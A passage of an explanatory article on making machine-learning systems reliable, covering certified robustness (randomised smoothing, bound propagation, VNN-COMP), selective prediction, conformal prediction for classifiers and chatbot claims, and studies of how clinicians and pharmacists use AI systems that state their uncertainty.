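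2. The network labels a small batch of noisy copies, and the most frequent label becomes the candidate.
3. The network labels a much larger fresh batch, say 10,000 copies. From the number of votes for the candidate, the operator computes a cautious lower estimate $p$ of the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If $p$ is above ½, the system returns the candidate with a certified radius of
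$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$
where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $p$ is ½ or lower, it abstains.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. No perturbation with a Euclidean norm below 0.64 can change the label that most noisy copies would receive.

The proof uses the same geometry as the isoperimetric inequality from the section on causes. Perturbing the input by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies with the candidate label from the others, and the shift points straight at it. The candidate's probability then falls from $p$ to

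$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above ½ as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than $R$. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the candidate's share from 90% to 61% at worst, so it keeps its majority.

The system abstains when the vote is too close. Suppose the operator wants to be 99.9% sure of each lower estimate. If the candidate gets 5,100 of 10,000 votes, its true probability might be below ½, so the system abstains. With 5,200 votes, the lower estimate is slightly above ½, so the system gives an answer with a tiny radius.

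The computation needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate is 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.6 for $\sigma=0.5$. If a million copies all agreed, the radius would be about 2.2. Raising $\sigma$ also increases the radius for a given $p$, but stronger noise hides details the network uses, so $p$ falls and the system makes more mistakes or abstains more often.

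A radius of 0.64 is also small for an ImageNet photograph, which at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, a Euclidean norm of 0.64 allows a change of only 0.0017 to each, less than half a brightness level. The attacks in the table of records change each number by up to four levels, which gives a norm of up to about 6.

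### Certifying an answer by tracking bounds

Bound propagation instead works through the network layer by layer. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take under the allowed perturbations and calculates the range of each neuron's possible outputs. If the right class's score stays above all the others throughout the resulting ranges, the answer is certified.

Simple ranges are often too pessimistic. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the right class leads by

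$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.1$$

Both neurons equal $x$, so they cancel out and the lead is always 0.1. But if we treat the neurons separately, each can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the lead seems to range from −0.1 to 0.3. Linear bound propagation avoids this by expressing each neuron in terms of the original inputs, so the neurons still cancel out and the proof succeeds.

If $x$ can lie between −0.1 and 0.3, the ReLU may be on or off, and one straight line no longer describes it exactly. Branch and bound splits the problem into the case where $x$ is negative and the case where it isn't. In each case the neurons are linear and the lead is 0.1. With enough splitting, the method gives an exact answer, either a proof or a counterexample. But 40 undecided neurons can require $2^{40}$ cases, about a trillion, so a good tool has to settle most cases in large groups.

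Researchers compare neural network verification tools in a yearly competition. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, and the participants fix their settings before they see the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics chips. For smaller networks, it also uses integer programming, representing each undecided ReLU as a yes-or-no variable and passing the problem to a standard solver.

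The 2026 benchmarks included ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools can't necessarily certify VGG-16 for every photograph. Difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on how many neurons a perturbation leaves undecided, so a tiny change to a large network's input can be easier to handle than a bigger change to a small network's input. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours, which averages 3.6 minutes per case for 100 cases.

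A tool earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a harmful perturbation has to provide it, because the organisers can easily check it by running the network on the perturbed input. They have no similarly quick way to check that no such perturbation exists.

Certified accuracy is still well below accuracy in attack tests. The certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's 2021 comparison reached 39% certified accuracy for pixel changes of up to 4/255, while the leading classifier without a certificate now reaches 75% in attack tests with changes twice as large.

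### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get a certificate for every photograph, because its answer never changes.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more realistic stable networks classify images as people do. The study took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images to which two of them confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choices 85% to 87% of the time.

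The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers always disagreed and people had to pick one of their two labels, so each choice matched exactly one classifier. The test still shows that none of the four classifiers reliably matched people's choices. A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to create the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were deliberately odd, so the gap may be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

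The certified perturbations may also differ from those that occur in use. If a camera moves slightly and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the values along sharp edges change by far more than a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows, although a person would hardly notice. Fog, blur and a new scanner cause similar problems. An operator can compute a certificate for each new input, but there is no guarantee that the network will be as accurate on foggy pictures as it was on the clear ones in the test.

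Rounding leaves a smaller gap, because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on a computer with limited precision. The competition's earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a network safe, another could present a counterexample, and both could count as correct. For 2026, the organisers no longer accept counterexamples that fall even slightly outside the permitted inputs. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still give different results on different software.

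### Language models and harmless rewording

Both kinds of certificate need a precise list of the allowed changes. For text, one option is to list permitted synonyms for each word. If a review has 20 words with five choices each, there are $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion, which is too many to test one by one. But a network receives each word as a list of numbers, so bound propagation can check every version at once by using a range that covers all five choices for each word. The 2026 competition included a text benchmark called safenlp. α,β-CROWN's developers list transformers, the design behind chatbots, among the networks it supports.

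But this is a long way from certifying a chatbot. Its network is much larger than those in the competition, and besides swapping synonyms, real users change the word order, add a greeting or split a question into two sentences. Nobody can list all the sentences that mean the same thing, so there is no defined set of inputs for the proof to cover. A synonym list can also be wrong, because "cold" and "chilly" are interchangeable for weather but not for an illness.

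Random testing can provide a weaker, average-case guarantee. Suppose a program randomly rewords a question 300 times, and the chatbot gives the same answer every time. If fewer than 99% of the program's rewordings led to that answer, the chance of 300 agreements in a row would be below 5%, since $0.99^{300}=0.049$. We can therefore be fairly confident that at least 99% of this program's rewordings lead to the same answer. The answer may still change if the question is reworded in other ways, and a chatbot that consistently gives the same wrong answer would also pass the test.

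Adversarial training can include reworded questions, but it too covers only the kinds of change that developers think of. Bartoldson and colleagues mention that researchers already doubt whether it is practical to make large models robust to deliberate attacks, given how much computing this takes even for tiny photographs.

### The European legal requirement

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The article lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses that providers must address where appropriate. It sets no perturbation size or minimum robust accuracy, so a provider has to justify what is appropriate for its own system.

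These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most such systems, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new Article 113 sets the date at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. According to the National Law Review, AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, also gets more time. The new date for these is 2 August 2028, so software that reconstructs or reads scans may not have to meet the requirement until then.

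## How can a system be made to abstain when it may be wrong?

Practical systems that abstain are designed to keep errors rare rather than eliminate them, unlike the AI with the "I don't know" function described earlier, which is never wrong.

### Answering only the most certain cases

A system can abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, which researchers call selective prediction. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. The operator can fix the coverage (the share of cases answered) and aim for the fewest errors, or fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible. To answer 80% of cases, for example, the operator runs the network on labelled cases it hasn't trained on and sets the threshold at a confidence that 80% of them reach.

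Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. We sort the scans by confidence into five groups of 200 and count the errors in each:

| | Useful ranking | Useless ranking | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most certain fifth | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Next fifth | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| Middle fifth | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Next fifth | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Least certain fifth | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Error rate, all scans answered | 10% | 10% | 10% |
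| Error rate without the least certain fifth | 5% | 10% | 0% |

With the useful ranking, abstaining on the least certain fifth leaves 40 errors in 800 answers, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% but also withholds 140 right answers. With the useless ranking, the system withholds 180 right answers and the error rate stays at 10%. The risk-coverage curve falls to 1% at 20% coverage with the useful ranking and stays flat with the useless one.

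Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of a perfect ranking. If its accuracy is $a$ when it answers everything, the best possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a\end{cases}$$

With $a=0.9$, a perfect ranking avoids all errors up to 90% coverage. The useful ranking reaches 95% accuracy at 80% coverage, 5 points below the perfect ranking. Poor ranking can cause such a gap, but so can scans that are ambiguous even to an ideal classifier, a network that is too simple, too few test cases, or new data that differ from the old. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, temperature scaling improved calibration but, as expected, did not improve ranking.

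### Where the ranking comes from

Using the highest softmax share takes no extra computation. A deep ensemble takes more, because the developer trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their softmax shares. The networks tend to disagree on cases that the training data don't settle, so disagreement may be a sign of error.

Bayesian methods replace the single set of weights with many sets that fit the training data. Doing this exactly is infeasible for a large network, so developers use approximations. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run one network many times, often 50, and switch off a different random selection of neurons each time.

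Either method produces several predictions for each case. One way to turn them into a score is mutual information, which measures only disagreement. For $M$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ with average $\bar p$, it is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose four networks examine two scans. For the first, all four give a 50% chance of cancer. For the second, two give 95% and two give 5%. The average is 50% for both scans, so an operator who uses averaged softmax shares will treat both as highly uncertain. Mutual information is 0.49 for the second scan but zero for the first, so an operator who relies on it would accept an answer for the first scan that is no better than a coin flip.

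Detectors of unfamiliar inputs estimate how far an input lies from the training data. One type compares the network's internal values for a new image with the typical values for each class. This could catch the pictures of house numbers that a classifier of animals and vehicles had labelled with 80% confidence. But a network may still label an unfamiliar image correctly or mislabel an ordinary one.

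Developers can also train a network to abstain, for example by adding an extra class for "no answer".

### Does anything beat plain softmax?

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all of these families except deep ensembles, and none beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of conditions. They measured the error rate among the answers given, averaged over all thresholds. On wildlife camera photographs, this average was 6.2% for softmax confidence and 14.3% for ConfidNet, which uses an extra network trained to predict the softmax probability of the correct class.

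A detector based on distance from the training data did well only with very unfamiliar images. For one large network trained on CIFAR-100, its average error was 22.2% when the test included images from another dataset, against 25.5% for softmax. But when the test images showed new varieties of familiar classes, its error was 15.8%, against 7.0% for softmax.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that a simple change, calculating with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, lowered one CIFAR-10 network's average error from 0.35% to 0.10%. With 32-bit numbers, computers round a softmax share such as 0.9999999999 to 1, which creates ties among the most confident answers.

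Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner. Most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in a more recent medical study, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained ensembles of five networks to recognise cancer in ultrasound images of the thyroid gland. They chose mutual information as their main score in advance, but it was the worst score at ranking errors. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.045 for mutual information and 0.031 for averaged softmax. Images on which all five networks were uncertain may explain the difference. Single networks with plain softmax averaged 0.032, so using an ensemble helped little.

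Ensembles do more for accuracy and calibration. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble was the best of four methods on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. But its calibration error rose from 0.007 on clean photographs to 0.206 under the strongest corruptions, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%. It makes sense for operators to start with softmax and switch only if another method does better on their own data.

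### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold comes with no guarantee of its own. Conformal prediction provides one by returning a set of possible labels instead of a single label. It works with any trained classifier:

1. Collect 99 labelled cases that the network has not trained on.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the network puts little trust in the right label. A common choice is 1 minus the right label's softmax share.
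3. Choose an error target, say 10%. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ cases and a target of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so a label needs a softmax share of at least 15% to be included in the set. A photograph with 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for fox gets the set "cat or dog". If the shares are 87%, 12% and 2%, the set is just "cat".

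In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of cases whose set contains the right label. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the standard guarantee:

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P(\text{the set contains the right label})\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 cases and a 10% target, coverage is between 90% and 91%. This requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, as it is when all of them are independent draws from the same source. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which are at or below the threshold. Ties between scores can raise this figure, so the upper limit assumes there are none. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or overconfident, but a poor network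 will produce large sets.

The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible choices of the 99 old ones. The threshold from one particular choice of 99 will typically cover between 87% and 93% of later cases. Coverage can also differ greatly between groups. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 adults but only 45% of 100 children, they still contain it for 900 of the 1,000 patients. So a doctor can't tell a child's parents that the set has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis.

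A separate threshold for children would solve this problem, but it requires calibration cases from children. With a 10% target and fewer than nine such cases, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the only safe set contains every label. Rare classes cause a similar problem. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated experts who identify a species correctly whenever the set contains it. In tests on photographs of plants and animals, a modified score improved the experts' accuracy on the species they had identified worst and slightly reduced it on those they had identified best.

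A system that uses conformal sets can answer when the set has one label and otherwise pass the case to a person. But the 90% coverage applies to all cases together, and may be lower among the cases the system answers. Suppose a test has two possible results, and 500 of 1,000 patients get a set containing both. Those sets always include the correct result, so if 10% of all the sets are wrong, all 100 errors are among the other 500 patients, an error rate of 20%.

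### Removing doubtful claims from a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer can mix true and false claims, so it may be better to delete the doubtful ones than to withhold the whole answer. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to do this. Their method splits an answer into claims and gives each a risk score based, for instance, on the model's own confidence.

To set the threshold, a person first marks the claims in 99 sample answers as true or false. For each answer, we note the lowest risk score among its false claims, because a threshold above that score would keep a false claim. The 10th smallest of these 99 scores becomes the threshold, and the method keeps only claims with risk scores below it. For a new question from the same source, the probability that all the claims it keeps are true is at least 90%.

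*IntroConformal* (2026) filters claims about images and limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain, rather than the share of answers that contain any falsehood. With 100 answers of ten claims each, a 10% limit on false claims would allow one in every answer, while a 10% limit on answers containing any falsehood would allow only about 10 such answers.

A system could satisfy both limits by deleting every claim, so we also have to check how much of the answer remains. *Differentiable Conformal Training* and its predecessors guarantee truth but not completeness, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that filtering often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful. Having a language model rewrite the remaining claims can introduce new false ones. The 2026 paper therefore proposes calibrating how the model generates whole answers instead of cutting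 claims afterwards.

Reasoning is harder to filter because one claim may depend on another. If the filter deletes the third step of a calculation, a fourth step that relies on it no longer makes sense. Later methods map these dependencies and remove dependent steps together, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that a reliable map may not be available in practice.

Filtering also works poorly against errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose 15% of answers contain a false claim that the model repeats every time, so the claim's risk score is near zero. To keep falsehoods out of 90% of answers, the filter needs a threshold near zero, which also deletes almost every true claim.

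The guarantee depends on who marks the sample claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows another language model to judge whether a reference text supports each claim. The guarantee then concerns that model's judgments, which may be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over topics, so it could hold overall even if medical answers contain far more errors than historical ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to chosen groups of questions.

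### When new cases differ from the old ones

Sadib and colleagues' system could recommend a biopsy, suggest that none was needed, or leave the decision to a radiologist. They set its thresholds on one dataset, with the aim that at least 95% of its biopsy recommendations would be for malignant nodules. They then applied the same thresholds to 614 images from another dataset.

| | Left to a radiologist | Biopsy recommendations that were right |
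|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, standard setting | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| New dataset, standard setting | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| New dataset, stricter setting | 83.7% | 76.6% |

The system abstained more often on the unfamiliar images, but not often enough to meet its target. The decline was partly due to cancer being present in only 38% of the new images, compared with 71% of the original ones. When a disease is rarer, a larger share of positive results are false alarms. But the networks were also much worse at distinguishing cancer from harmless nodules on the new images, and their calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

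Conformal prediction loses its guarantee in this situation because the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. A hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on its own labelled cases, and 99 are enough for a 10% error target. If the network is less accurate on these cases, the prediction sets will be larger.

Deliberate perturbations are harder to deal with. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), changes too small to see can drastically reduce coverage. With our threshold of 0.85, an attacker only has to lower the right label's share from 20% to 14% to remove it from the set.

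Robust conformal methods enlarge the set to allow for perturbations. If no permitted perturbation can change a label's score by more than $\Delta$, we raise the threshold by $\Delta$. If the right label was in the original set for the clean photograph, it will then be in the enlarged set for the perturbed one. We can calculate $\Delta$ by multiplying the score's Lipschitz constant by the maximum size of the perturbation. If the constant is 3 and the maximum size is 0.03, $\Delta$ is 0.09 and the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.94. The set for our first photograph grows from "cat or dog" to "cat, dog or fox", which is certain to contain the right label but is uninformative because it includes every possible label.

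Researchers have tried to keep the sets small or reduce the computation:

- *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. It can also leave the sets as they are and calculate how far their coverage could fall for any size of perturbation.
- Methods based on randomised smoothing usually need many noisy copies of an input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one, because it certifies the coverage of the whole procedure.
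- Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration cases as well. With a suitable attack, coverage stays close to the target over a range of attack strengths, and adversarial training makes the sets smaller.

Like the certificates in the previous section, these methods cover only perturbations up to a limited size, so a hospital with a new scanner would still have to recalibrate.

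### Handing cases to people

A radiologist in the interview study *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Software that abstains too often isn't much use either, because it saves little work. On the new dataset, the thyroid system passed 84% of scans to a radiologist.

The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a review, as in the scoring rule proposed for language models. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a review, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 95%, because at 95% the expected harm of answering equals that of one review ($0.05\times20=1$). This assumes that the system's confidence is calibrated and that the reviewer is always right and has time for every case.

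The Dutch breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a system that makes the decision alone if it is certain and leaves all other mammograms to the usual two readers. The Radiological Society of North America describes the results in a press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The researchers used 41,469 past examinations, half to set the system's thresholds and half to test them.

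The system was certain about 38% of examinations. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and the rate of recalls for further tests was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AI ranked examinations by cancer risk much better when it was certain, so its stated uncertainty was informative. Younger women with dense breasts received uncertain results more often, so the saving in work would differ between groups. The AI alone would make 19% of the decisions to recall a woman, though most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram.

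Because this study used old scans, it can't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases the AI found difficult. A randomised trial, MASAI, tested AI in actual screening. HealthDay (2026) reports that 105,934 women took part, and that cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. This met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI support was no worse. But Lund University explains that the AI's estimate of cancer risk determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan. The trial therefore supports using AI to divide up the work, but it doesn't test whether an AI can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

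### Do people respond well to stated uncertainty?

Some systems always answer but show their uncertainty, so that the user can decide when to check. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 30 pharmacists. The pharmacists compared photographs of pills with reference pictures and accepted or rejected each one. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a chart of its uncertainty. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would encounter enough mistakes.

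| Situation | Correct decisions, advice only | Correct decisions, advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting it | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting it | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting it | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty did better in three of the four situations, but they rejected more correctly filled prescriptions when the AI's advice was right. That was the most common situation, so their overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.1% compared with 94.2%. Without any AI, pharmacists' accuracy was 91.3%.

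The most dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong drug on the AI's advice, and the evidence on this is very limited. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so there were 30 decisions per group. The rates of 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 correct decisions.

Showing an AI's uncertainty can also make people trust it more without helping them find its mistakes. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with language models, showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations between statements made people less likely to click links or search the web. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they could see its uncertainty,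 they rated their trust in it higher (3.8 instead of 3.2 out of 5) and took 39 seconds per review instead of 45, which is an improvement only if they still notice the wrong outlines.

Conformal sets are no easier to use. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that people have no single best way to act on one. With a threshold of 0.85, a photograph rated 51% cat and 49% dog gets the set "cat or dog", and so does one rated 80% cat and 20% dog. Somebody who sees only the set can't tell which label is more likely. Also showing the percentages would help if they are reasonably well calibrated.
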